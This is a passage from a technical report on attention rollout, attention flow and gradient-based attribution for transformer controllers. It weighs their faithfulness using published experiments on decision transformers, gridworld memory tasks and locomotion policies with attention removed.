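Rollout would be exact for a simple network in which each layer replaced a token's vector with the average of that vector and the attention-weighted mean of the incoming vectors. If the old reading were 10 and the current one 2, the current position would hold 4.4 after layer 1 and 4.96 after layer 2, which is 0.37 × 10 + 0.63 × 2. A trained transformer differs from this network in several ways, so how well rollout approximates it has to be tested empirically.

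### The original evaluation

Abnar and Zuidema trained their model to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model had six layers of eight heads and no causal mask, and it reached 96% accuracy. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They compared these changes with the attention scores over 2,000 sentences, using Spearman's rank correlation.

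| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the final layer, both methods agreed with the replacement test far better than raw attention did. The gap was smaller when Abnar and Zuidema used gradients as the reference, with agreement of 0.54 for rollout, 0.61 for flow and 0.46 for raw attention.

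In the table, raw attention in layer 1, where each position still holds only its own word, reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout through all six layers. On this task, displaying the first layer instead of the last would have worked about as well as rollout.

The improvement nearly disappeared on another model. In a DistilBERT model (a compressed BERT) that classified the sentiment of film reviews, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With 100 sentences and standard deviations of about 0.2, these differences are too small to matter in practice. A good result for rollout on one controller would therefore be weak evidence that it works on another.

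### What the scores leave out

If we set the old reading's value vectors to zero in both layers of the example and hold all the attention weights fixed, the old reading can no longer influence the current position through attention. Its scores are still 0.20, 0.37 and 0.40, because none of the three calculations uses the value vectors. In a running controller, the change in layer 1's output would also alter the weights in layer 2, which might shift the scores, but they would not fall to zero.

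Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed share of one half in every layer, whatever the network has learned. Later measurements on BERT, described above, put the share of a token's updated vector that came from other tokens closer to a fifth. In the example, the old reading's rollout score would fall from 0.37 to 0.16 if attention supplied a fifth of each layer's output instead of half.

Averaging the heads can hide a similar difference. The layer 1 weights of (0.6, 0.4) could be the average of one head with (1, 0) and another with (0.2, 0.8). If the first head's output matrix were close to zero, only the second head would affect the result, and the old reading's rollout score should be 0.19. Erel and colleagues argue that averaging is reasonable when the heads are alike but can dilute the signal when some are uninformative.

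Treating each head separately doesn't fully solve this, because every layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them on. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that head 3 in one layer need not be related to head 3 in the next. They still found single-head flows useful, because heads tended to keep their roles.

Neither method represents the feed-forward networks between attention layers. Such a network could suppress the old pressure reading below a limit and pass it on strongly above it, yet the attention weights, and so the rollout score, could be the same in both cases. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to transformers that predict a single number, accordingly treats its results as describing propagation through attention, not how the network's internal vectors change.

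Like raw attention weights, the scores have no sign. If the old reading pushes the valve 3 points open and the current one pushes it 3 points shut, the effects cancel and the valve doesn't move, but rollout could still give both readings high scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) raise this objection to rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and add that it tends to highlight irrelevant tokens.

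In Liu and colleagues' removal test, described earlier, the feature that raw attention ranked highest worked against the prediction in 31% of cases on business reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives it a sign, and that sign was wrong for the top-ranked feature in only 2%, 3% and 6% of cases. Using only the gradient's sign or only its size gave intermediate results, so both contributed. The errors also became more common as the models gained layers, which is a concern for methods meant for deep networks.

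### Adding value size and gradients

One repair is to multiply each attention weight by the size of what it carries. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score token $j$'s contribution to token $i$ as

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $f(x)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Zeroing the old reading's transformed vectors now brings its score to zero in each layer, as it should.

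In BERT, the correction matters most for tokens with little content. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared each token's attention weight with the length of its transformed vector. For the marker that separates two passages, the rank correlation was −0.69, so larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary words it was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they didn't receive less attention. A robot policy discussed later in this report shows a similar pattern.

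This score still has no sign, so two long vectors pointing in opposite directions each get a high score even though they cancel when the layer adds them. A vector can also be long in a direction that the controller's output network doesn't respond to. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, weighting by vector length and raw attention were among the worst methods at identifying the direction of an effect.

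Chefer and colleagues use gradients instead. Their method explains one chosen output at a time, and for a controller that could be the valve command. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the chosen output, pass a fixed total of "relevance" back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs to that step according to their contributions.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every attention weight.
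3. Multiply the relevance of each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiply the layers together as in rollout.

For each layer, this replaces the attention matrix in rollout with

$$\bar{A} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\big]$$

where $\nabla A$ holds the gradients, $R$ the relevance scores, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $+$ removes the negative ones and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The gradient for a weight depends on the value that the weight multiplies, so a token with a zero value vector gets no credit through attention. It also depends on everything above the layer, including the feed-forward networks, at least for small changes.

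Once the negative products are removed, a reading that pushes the valve shut looks the same as one with no effect, because it doesn't get a negative score. To find the readings that push the valve shut, an engineer could repeat the calculation for the negative of the valve command.

Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over rollout and other methods, but some of their tests bear on faithfulness and others on plausibility. For faithfulness, they removed parts of an image in order of their scores and tracked the model's accuracy. For plausibility, they checked whether the highlighted pixels covered the object, or whether the highlighted text matched a passage that people had marked. Their follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), extends the approach to models that combine two kinds of input, such as images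 and text.

### The game behind the Shapley claim

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) defend attention flow on theoretical grounds. They argue that it inherits the guarantees of the Shapley value, whereas raw attention and rollout cannot. The Shapley value is a game-theoretic way to divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Each player receives the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every possible joining order. This division always exists, is unique for a given game, and gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff.

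The claim concerns a game whose players are tokens in the same layer, such as all the inputs. An algorithm computes one maximum flow through the whole network, with all the tokens sending flow at once. The payoff for a group of tokens is the part of that flow that passes through them. Since the flow stays fixed, each token adds the same amount whichever tokens joined before it, and that amount is its Shapley value.

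In the two-layer example, the pipes into the final vector can carry 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.00 in total. The old reading sends 0.1 directly. The current position in layer 1 can receive 0.3 from the old reading and 0.7 from the current one, but it can pass on only 0.9. The maximum-flow problem doesn't determine how the unused 0.1 is split between the two readings, so the old reading's total can be anything from 0.30 to 0.40. The Shapley value is unique once the payoff is fixed, but here the payoff depends on which of several maximum flows the algorithm returns.

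Metzger and colleagues identified the mistake in the proof, which assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity in higher layers, so blocking one can increase the flow through another. If we recompute the maximum flow for every group of tokens, the old reading alone can send 0.40, the current one alone 0.70, and both together 1.00. The Shapley values of the game defined by these maximum flows are 0.35 and 0.65, which differ from the flow scores of 0.40 and 0.70.

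Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value by construction, which they themselves call a trivial result. In the example, the payoff for the two readings together is 1.10, which is more than the network can carry.

None of these games has the valve position as its payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but say it reflects the model's confidence. The zero-value test counts against even that claim, because removing all the content that the old reading passes on would leave every payoff unchanged.

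A Shapley value for the action would be more informative. It would credit both of the duplicated pressure sensors described earlier, which each score zero in a removal test. If the controller opens the valve 2 points further when it has one or both readings than when it has neither, each sensor gets 1 point. Computing the values exactly is impractical because a decision transformer with 89 tokens has about 6 × 10²⁶ groups of inputs, so one would have to estimate them from a sample of random orderings of the inputs. One would also have to decide what the controller should receive in place of a missing reading.

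### Applying the methods to a decision transformer

A decision transformer with the usual token order predicts the action from the last state token, so the relevant row of the rollout matrix is the one for that token. The row contains a score for every return-to-go, state and past action in the window. Adding up the scores for each type shows roughly how attention is divided among the user's target, the sensor readings and the controller's earlier actions.

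Past actions complicate this division. If the controller opened the valve two minutes ago because pressure had risen, the token for that action carries information about the pressure. Rollout traces information through the layers during a single decision, but not through the plant and the controller's earlier decisions. It therefore assigns the influence to the action token, even if the pressure reading that prompted the action has already left the window.

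The causal mask creates a larger problem. The first token in the window can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it, so a random walk that reaches the first token stays there. If the current reading in the two-token example gave the old one a weight of only 0.2 in each of eight layers, the old reading's rollout score would be 0.57.

Suppose every token in a 30-step decision transformer divides its attention equally among the tokens it may read. Two-layer rollout then gives the oldest return-to-go 3.5 times the score of the newest, and three-layer rollout gives it about ten times the score. Wang, Liu and colleagues consider such old return tokens redundant.

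Abnar and Zuidema warn that both their methods favour early tokens under a causal mask, and advise correcting for the number of tokens each position can read. Metzger and colleagues propose correcting flow so that every token gets the same score if all the connections have the same capacity. Without this correction, the first of 89 tokens would score 89 times as much as the last.

After the correction, the score shows whether a token received more attention than its position alone would explain. But early tokens have more routes to the output, and a network with even attention and similar values might mix in more of their content. An engineer asking how much old data reached the action would therefore want the uncorrected score.

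Unlike a class label, an action can also consist of several numbers. A controller for a seven-joint robot arm outputs seven numbers from the same final vector, and rollout produces a single map for all of them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses rollout on images of products, notes the equivalent limitation for classifiers, where the map is the same whichever class one wants to explain. Gradient-weighted relevance can produce a separate map for each joint, but this requires seven backward passes.

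Combining those maps requires deciding how much weight to give each joint. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice for navigation policies in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*. They converted the planned moves into positions and headings, then added the position error to the angle error, scaled by the ratio of a forward step to a turning step. A different scale could have changed which inputs appeared most important.

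Gradients also have a weakness in control, because many controllers squeeze their output into a fixed range, and near the ends of that range a small change in any reading hardly moves the action. If a pressure spike has driven the valve fully open, every gradient may be close to zero, including the one for the spike. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, since the output still responds along part of that path.

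### Tests on policies

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested several of these repairs on policies that follow written instructions to steer a simulated robot through buildings. At each step, the policy chooses the next location from a short list. The researchers deleted important words from the instructions before the first step, since the policy may have stored their meaning before the step being tested. They then forced the robot to repeat its original moves, so that it saw the same views, and checked whether its choice at the tested step changed.

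The table shows how often deleting the highest-scoring words changed the decision of the transformer policy, Rec-VLN-BERT, in buildings it had not seen in training. The deletions removed 4 words from each short instruction (30 words on average) and 26 from each long one (113 on average).

| Method | Short instructions | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last module | 28.7% | 47.2% |
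| Attention weighted by vector length | 29.4% | 49.7% |
| Gradient | 36.3% | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 73.4% |

Correcting for vector length barely improved on raw attention, while integrated gradients did much better than both. The correction helped more in a recurrent policy, where it raised the figure for short instructions from 21.3% to 26.7%, but integrated gradients reached 49.4%. Chen and colleagues give no result for deleting random words, so the table can be used to rank the methods but not to tell how far the weakest ones beat chance. They also left out rollout, flow and relevance propagation.

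They also compared integrated gradients with the words people had marked as the reason for each move. On steps where both were available, deleting the words people had marked changed 36.7% of the transformer policy's decisions, while deleting the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1%. An operator who preferred the explanation that matched human judgement would therefore have chosen the one less faithful to the policy.

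This affects how to read the results of Makowski and colleagues, who compared integrated gradients with direct interventions on four newer navigation policies. For the interventions, they blurred parts of the image or altered the instruction and measured the change in the planned path. They then checked how much of each method's highlighted area fell within regions that people had marked as important at 200 decision points. For the most strongly highlighted 1% of pixels, interventions scored 0.66 and integrated gradients 0.52 on one policy, but 0.48 and 0.47 on another. The comparison favours interventions as a match for human judgement, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients described the policies less accurately.

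The most direct evidence on rollout comes from driving, where Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found it more selective than summing the attention weights but more likely to miss vehicles that mattered. Some robotics researchers still show attention from a single layer. The maps for *SLIM-0.5B* (2026), a robot manipulation policy, show the highest attention any action token gave to each part of the image in layer 15. Its developers describe the maps as a qualitative diagnostic, not causal attribution, which is fair for maps from one layer.

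Different explanations can all score well on a deletion test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines policies that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop that a gradient method ranked highest changed the next decision in about 47% to 52% of steps. Two other attribution methods came within 2 percentage points of that on average, yet the three disagreed about which kinds of input mattered most. For the policy with an attention-based encoder, altering the top-ranked stop changed 47% of decisions after training and 27% when the network was untrained and had random weights, so more than half of the trained figure could arise without the network having learned anything about routes.

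## Memory tasks where the attention map looks right

Attention maps are most convincing when a controller has to remember something. If the right move depends on an object that the agent saw twenty steps ago and can no longer see, the residual path from the current token cannot supply that information, so it normally has to arrive through attention. (The agent could also store it in its own position, for instance by keeping to the left of a corridor after seeing a green light.) Anyone who knows the task also knows which moment in the history should matter, and can check at a glance whether the map is bright there.

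### Key-to-Door

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), who introduced the decision transformer, tested it on a small grid world called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The training episodes consisted of random moves, and the model received the whole episode as context instead of a fixed window. The table gives success rates.

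| Method | 1,000 random episodes | 10,000 random episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Imitating successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitating all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random moves | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Conservative Q-learning is a standard method for learning from logs. It estimates the future reward of each action by passing reward information back one step at a time, and it did poorly over this many steps.

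These success rates are weak evidence of memory. In the last room, the best move is towards the door whether or not the agent has the key, since nothing else there earns a reward. The return token also makes remembering the key unnecessary, because in the training data a return-to-go of 1 in the last room occurs only in episodes where the agent had picked up the key and later reached the door. A model given this target can head for the door without using information from the first room.

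The attention map comes from a different version of the model. To test whether a transformer could also predict rewards, Chen, Lu and colleagues modified it to output returns as well as actions and withheld the first return token, leaving the model to predict it. The model's estimated chance of a reward then rose or fell during the episode. The map overlays the attention weights from all time steps of one successful episode, and it peaks near the steps where the agent picks up the key and reaches the door. Chen, Lu and colleagues took the peaks as a sign that the model had learned to associate these events with the reward, which would help it predict returns accurately.

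This is a reasonable hypothesis about return prediction, because an agent at the door will earn a reward only if it has the key. It is not evidence about why the agent moved towards the door, because the modified network produces actions and returns from the same attention layers, and the map does not show which weights served which output. Chen, Lu and colleagues also did not alter the key or the attention weights to see whether the predicted return changed.

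### The beacon and the flags

Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, used tasks in which the action depends on memory. Their network takes in up to 50 recent observations and estimates the total future reward of each move, and the agent takes the move with the highest estimate. In one gridworld, coloured beacons stand at one end of a corridor and two flags of different colours stand at the other. The agent must go to the flag that matches the beacons. It sees only a block of six cells in front of it, so the beacons are usually out of view by the time it finds a flag.

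On the 7-by-7 version of this grid, the agents succeeded 75% of the time, averaged over five training runs. A network without memory never got above 50% on any of the tasks. An agent that ignored the beacons and guessed between the flags would be right about half the time, so the success rate alone is good evidence that the agents used the beacons. The attention map could also show where in the history they read the colour from.

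In the main example, every observation after the agent sees the green beacon attends strongly to that sighting, including the one where the green flag comes into view. In a more striking example from a smaller grid, the agent can see only the green flag but needs the blue one. It attends to its sighting of the blue beacon and to its very first observation, which showed both flags, and then backs towards the blue flag. The map seems to explain how the agent could find a flag it could not see.

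Esslinger and colleagues caution that researchers are still studying attention weights as a tool for explanation, citing Jain and Wallace as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter. But in the same sentence they write that the weights reveal which observations the agent finds most valuable. They then conclude from the map that the agent has correctly learned which observations matter.

The 7-by-7 maps also omit weights below 0.2 for readability. Since the weights in a row sum to one, at most five observations can appear in any row. Suppose the beacon gets a weight of 0.25 and the other 49 observations share the rest equally, at about 0.015 each. The beacon has about 16 times the weight of any other observation, but the map would show only its bar and hide three quarters of the attention. If the hidden observations had similar value vectors, their combined contribution could exceed the beacon's.

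The network has two layers of eight heads, and Esslinger and colleagues do not say which of the 16 attention matrices they plotted, or whether they averaged them. If each matrix independently had a one in ten chance of highlighting the beacon by accident, the chance that at least one did would be 81%.

The attention from every later observation to the beacon also has several possible explanations. The network may be carrying the colour forward at each step. It may be recording only that the agent has found a beacon, which raises the expected reward whatever the colour. Or the beacon's token may be an attention sink, which receives much attention but passes on little content. All three would produce the same stripe down the attention map.

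### Changing what the agent remembers

An attention map that peaks at the key or the beacon looks plausible because the reader already expected attention there, as with the bright band at the pressure rise. If a map of the same network peaked in the empty corridor, it would look like noise, and an author would be less likely to publish it.

To test whether the map is faithful, one can change the remembered event and leave everything else as it was. For the beacon task, the test could run as follows:

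1. Record an episode in which the agent sees a green beacon and later has to choose between a green flag and a red one.
2. Change the beacon from green to red in every observation that shows it, and leave the other observations alone.
3. Give the network both histories and compare its estimates for each move at the flags.
4. As a comparison, make an edit of similar size to an observation that received little attention, such as a stretch of bare corridor.

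If the agent relied on the colour, its preference should switch to the red flag in step 3 and stay where it was in step 4. Changing the colour is more informative than deleting the observation, because an agent that has never seen a beacon may go looking for one, which would show that it needed a beacon but not that it used the colour. The edit also has to cover every sighting, since one leftover green beacon could be enough to preserve the agent's original preference.

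Passing this test would show that the action depended on the beacon, but not that the colour travelled by the route in the map. A corridor observation could have picked up the colour in the first layer and passed it on. Researchers can check the route by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another. They would keep the green history and all its attention weights, but replace the values that the current observation reads directly from the beacon's position with those from the red history. If the agent still preferred the green flag, the colour must have arrived some other way.

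In Key-to-Door, the corresponding edit would make the agent walk past the key and change any later observations that show whether the agent is carrying it. The predicted return at the door should then fall from near 1 to near 0, but the next move could stay the same because going to the door is still the best option. In that case, the attention peak at the key would accurately explain the network's return prediction but not its choice of action.

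Editing a past observation is easy in a gridworld, where a beacon's colour is a single number. It is harder in a chemical plant, because changing an old pressure reading without also changing the temperature that rose with it could create a history that the plant would never produce.

### Bloom's gridworld transformers

In 2023, Joseph Bloom analyzed a very small decision transformer using both attention and interventions. The model had one attention layer with two heads, and its input was only the current view and the target return, so it used no memory of earlier steps. The agent had to reach a green square without hitting obstacles that moved at random. A target return near 1 corresponded to success, 0 to surviving without reaching the square, and −1 to failure.

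Bloom used the weight matrices of one head to work out how the agent might avoid obstacles. An object directly ahead reduces the head's attention to the return token, which leaves more for the current view. What the head reads from the view then lowers the score for moving forward. Reading less from the return token also lowers this score, because that token's content raises it. This account includes what the head passes on, which an attention map does not show.

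Bloom then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. With a target of 0.9 and an obstacle ahead, replacing the same head's output raised the probability of moving forward from about 0 to 0.9. With a target of −1, the agent normally did not enter the green square. When it approached from above, replacing the other head's output raised the probability of entering to 0.48. When it approached from the left, replacing the feed-forward network's output changed its behaviour instead, raising the probability to 0.88.

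These tests identify the components each behaviour needs, but they do not test the claim that the head works by shifting its attention from the return to the view. A test of that claim could fix the head's attention at the weights it has when the way is clear and check whether the agent walks into an obstacle. Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

Attention played little part in the agent's avoidance of walls, so an attention map would not show why the agent stops at one. Bloom traced this behavior mainly to the encoding of the current view, which the residual connection carries straight to the output. By Bloom's rough calculation, a wall directly ahead contributes −3.17 to the agent's preference for moving forward over turning right, while the green square contributes +1.42.

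Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023) introduced a larger model, MemoryDT, whose task requires memory. The agent starts beside a key or a ball and walks to the end of a corridor, where there is a key on one side and a ball on the other. It should turn towards the object that matches the one at the start. On the usual route, only the first frame shows the starting object. MemoryDT has three layers with eight heads each and reads nine time steps.

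The map of one head in the first layer looks right, with later observations attending to the first frame. When Bloom changed the target return from 0.90 to 0, the observations still attended to the first frame, but the return and action tokens shifted much of their attention to one return token. The game history was the same in both cases, so part of the map depended on the target the user set.

Bloom also took a case where the model was undecided between left and right, and switched the starting object from a key to a ball. The model then preferred right by odds of about 3,900 to 1. Activation patching showed the information moving directly from the first frame's position to the current one. So in this case, an intervention supported the route that the attention map suggested.

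In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) ran the test described above for the beacon. They repeated the switch across the possible arrangements of objects, with both high and low target returns, and kept the rest of the trajectory fixed up to the point where the agent has taken four steps forward and has to turn. In most cases, the preferred turn flipped.

They also found that the model was detecting a single direction in the numerical encoding of the frame, which separated keys from balls at all the positions where the starting object might appear. They therefore predicted that decoys could fool the model. They left the real key in place and added two balls to the first frame, at positions where the agent would see the starting object if it had turned or looked back. In most cases the decoys produced 80% to 90% of the effect of switching the object, and at most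 92%. Editing the direction itself had similar effects.

An attention map could not have led to this result, because MemoryDT receives each frame as one token. The map has one cell for the first frame whether that frame contains a key, a ball, or a key and two decoys.

In one arrangement, with a high target return, the key on the left and the ball on the right, changing the starting object did not flip the agent's turn. Bloom and Bailey leave this unexplained. It appears to be the same arrangement in which Bloom had earlier seen the agent turn back to look again at the starting object when that object was a key. An agent that is going to look again has less need to choose its turn from memory. If the attention map pointed to the first frame here too, reading it as an explanation would give the wrong reason for the turn.

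Later work on memory has also used evidence beyond attention maps. *From memories to maps* (2025) analyses the internal mechanisms of transformers that learn new tasks from experience in their context, including how they retrieve memories when making a decision. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) isolates small subnetworks in a recurrent agent that are enough to store memories and act on them. Neither approach requires guessing in advance which past event should look important.

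### Maps in applied work

In the key and beacon tasks, a reader can compare the attention map with an event known to matter. Researchers who apply decision transformers to practical problems often have no such event, and use the map to find out what mattered. In the examples below, they rely more heavily on the map even though they test it less.

In *A Decision Transformer Approach to Grain Boundary Network Optimization*, Adair and Johnson (2024) used a decision transformer to design metals. Metals are made of small crystals called grains, and the boundaries between grains affect how fast hydrogen passes through. The model learned from nearly 900 recorded games in which people rotated the grains of a simulated nickel sample to speed up diffusion. At step 51 of one run, it chose to rotate grain 4. The highest attention scores for that grain were on grains 2 and 9, although grain 2 does not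 touch grain 4. Adair and Johnson suggest that the model may have learned that distant grains affect the result, but they did not test this by intervening on the trained model. They cite the original decision transformer paper as a precedent for reading attention in this way, and note that the meaning of attention scores is still in dispute.

One distant grain among the top two is weak evidence by itself. If the sample has ten grains and grain 4 touches five of the others, there is a 72% chance that two grains picked at random from the other nine include at least one that grain 4 does not touch.

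The model also gets information about distant grains from an encoding calculated from the whole network of boundaries. It adds this encoding to each grain's token before the first attention layer, so grain 4's token already contains some information about the rest of the sample. One could rotate grain 2 in the input and see whether the model still chooses grain 4, first with the encoding updated and then with it held at its original value. Comparing the two results would help show how much of any effect came through the encoding.

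Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf (2024), in *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy with Decision Transformer*, trained a model to suggest which of eight topics a counsellor should raise next. Its reward measures how well the patient and counsellor are working together. The attention weights in the final layer fell mostly on earlier exchanges in the window, and they inferred that some starting point in the recent conversation might be key to the recommendation. They support this by noting that models trained on 15 past exchanges mostly did better than models trained on 20. That result could equally count against their interpretation, since the shorter window leaves out the oldest exchanges.

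The causal mask, which favours early positions, may explain some of the pattern. If attention were spread evenly over the available positions at each step of a 20-step window, the first position would collect 72 times as much in total as the last. Gunal and colleagues normalise their totals but do not describe a correction for this. They also did not alter any conversation given to the trained model. A simple test would be to replace the earliest exchange with one from another session and see whether the recommended topic changes.

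In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) used a video game in which the agent makes several choices at once, such as turning, moving, sidestepping and attacking. They gave each choice its own token and combined it with an encoding of the current image, whereas a standard decision transformer packs all the choices into one action token. From the attention maps they inferred that states in which the agent attacks influence the attack action, and that some heads attend to earlier turns when the agent rounds a corner. They concluded that their model is easier to interpret than the standard one.

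The separate tokens make the map more detailed, because attention to an earlier attack now looks different from attention to an earlier turn. But every action token now also contains the image, so a bright cell on an attack token could mean that the model used the fact that it had attacked, the picture of the enemy, or both.

Moodley and colleagues compared their model with a version that left the image out of the action tokens. Without the image, the average reward in the game's corridor scenario fell from 14.9 to 12.3, out of a maximum of 22. Because the two models were trained separately, this is evidence about which design learns better, not about what either model used for a particular action. One could test their reading of the attention map by changing a past attack token to "no attack", keeping the image encoding inside it the same, and checking whether the agent still fires.

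## Locomotion controllers that still work with attention removed

A controller may not need attention for locomotion, though it does for memory tasks, where the current reading doesn't contain the answer. A simulated walking robot usually receives its joint angles and velocities at every step, and these can be enough to choose the next action. In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) removed attention from trained locomotion controllers, and several scored as well without it.

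The experiment grew out of a project to combine controllers for different robots into one by averaging their parameters. Lawson and Qureshi used three simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, which runs on two legs, Hopper, which hops on one, and Walker, which walks upright on two. Each body had its own decision transformer with three layers, one head per layer and token vectors of 128 numbers. Scores are on a standard scale where 100 is the performance of an expert policy.

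### Swapping attention between bodies

Lawson and Qureshi first took controllers trained on expert data and copied one layer at a time from one body's controller into another's. They left the input encoders and output networks in place because the bodies have different sensors and joints. Copying an attention layer reduced performance little or not at all, whatever the layer's depth, while copying a feed-forward layer reduced it more.

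They then swapped all the attention parameters at once, meaning the query, key, value and output matrices of every layer. These make up about a third of the transformer's 596,000 parameters. Swaps between HalfCheetah and Walker did not reduce performance, but swaps involving Hopper reduced it somewhat. Averaging all the layers of the HalfCheetah and Hopper transformers, including the feed-forward networks, brought the score close to zero, so the tasks are not so easy that any network would do well.

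Unlike the text-by-text swaps described earlier, this test replaced the part of the network that computes the weights and then ran whole episodes. It may have succeeded because the HalfCheetah and Walker controllers learned the same attention function, or because neither needs one. Lawson and Qureshi at first suggested that the learned attention was similar. To check how much the controllers relied on it, they tried untrained attention parameters.

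### Scores before and after removal

Researchers replaced the trained controllers' attention parameters with random ones or with "identity" parameters (weights of 1 and biases of 0), or removed attention altogether and let information pass along the residual connections.

They did this for controllers trained on three kinds of data. An expert policy generated the expert data, and a weaker policy generated the medium data. According to Chen, Lu and colleagues, the medium-expert data combine a million time steps from each policy.

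| Training data | Body | Original | Random | Identity | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | HalfCheetah | 89.9 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Expert | Walker | 109.4 | 109.7 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Expert | Hopper | 108.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 40.4 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Medium | Walker | 75.3 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Medium | Hopper | 76.4 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 88.6 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
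| Medium-expert | Walker | 109.4 | 84.6 | 82.6 | 86.9 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 108.3 | 77.2 | 66.8 | 74.1 |

With attention removed, HalfCheetah and Walker scores stayed within about a point of the originals on expert and medium data. On mixed data, HalfCheetah's score fell by more than half and Walker's by about a fifth. Hopper's score fell by about a third on all three types of data.

Controllers with random attention mostly did about as well as those with attention removed. This may be because transformers of this type normally start training with small random parameters, so an untrained attention block adds little to the residual path. If so, the random and removed columns report nearly the same test.

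### What remains without attention

As explained earlier, residual connections carry the current state token's vector from the input to the action. That vector also includes a learned encoding of the time step. Without attention, and leaving aside layer normalisation, the calculation is

$$x_0 = E(s_t) + e_t, \qquad x_l = x_{l-1} + F_l(x_{l-1}) \;\text{ for } l = 1, 2, 3, \qquad a_t = P(x_3)$$

where $E$ encodes the state, $e_t$ encodes the time step, $F_l$ is the feed-forward network in layer $l$ and $P$ is the output network. The return-to-go, the older states and the past actions have all dropped out. The result is an ordinary feed-forward policy that turns the current state and a clock into an action.

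Such a policy can imitate an expert whose actions depended only on the current state. It is still surprising that these controllers worked without retraining, because past actions help predict the next one even when the current state is enough, and training could easily have produced a network that relied on both. In the four cases where the controller kept its score, whatever attention added was too small to matter, had no effect on the later layers, or caused only differences that feedback could correct.

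The result also depends on token order. In the variant that puts the return-to-go last, removing attention would leave the controller without sensor input.

### Mixed data and the return-to-go

The token order may also explain the performance losses on mixed data. Suppose that in some state the medium policy applies a torque of 0.2 and the expert applies 0.8. A controller that receives only the state and trains on equal numbers of both examples minimises its squared error by predicting 0.5, which neither policy would choose. The return-to-go lets the controller distinguish the two policies, since higher returns tend to follow the expert's actions. But it is a separate token that can reach the action only through attention, so removing attention removes this information too. When all the data come from one policy, the controller doesn't need to make this distinction, so losing the return-to-go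 should not hurt performance.

This explanation is an inference, because Lawson and Qureshi report the pattern but don't propose a cause. The HalfCheetah results fit it well. With attention removed, the controller trained on mixed data scored 41.5, close to the 40.4 of the controller trained on medium data alone.

Self-attention clearly spreads the return-to-go through the sequence, and *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) also describes it this way. It is harder to establish whether scores fall without attention because the controller loses the return.

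The most direct evidence comes from robot-arm tasks. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) trained decision transformers on a single time step. The only tokens were the return-to-go and the current state, so attention could add only the return to the state token. They compared these models with transformers that had no return token. When trained on machine-generated data of mixed quality, the models succeeded at moving a can 92.8% of the time with the return and 48.7% without it. When trained on data from skilled human operators, the rates were 96% and 94.6%.

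*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) found a similar effect in a decision transformer that controls traffic signals. Retraining it on mixed-quality data without return tokens lengthened emergency vehicles' travel time by 26.7%.

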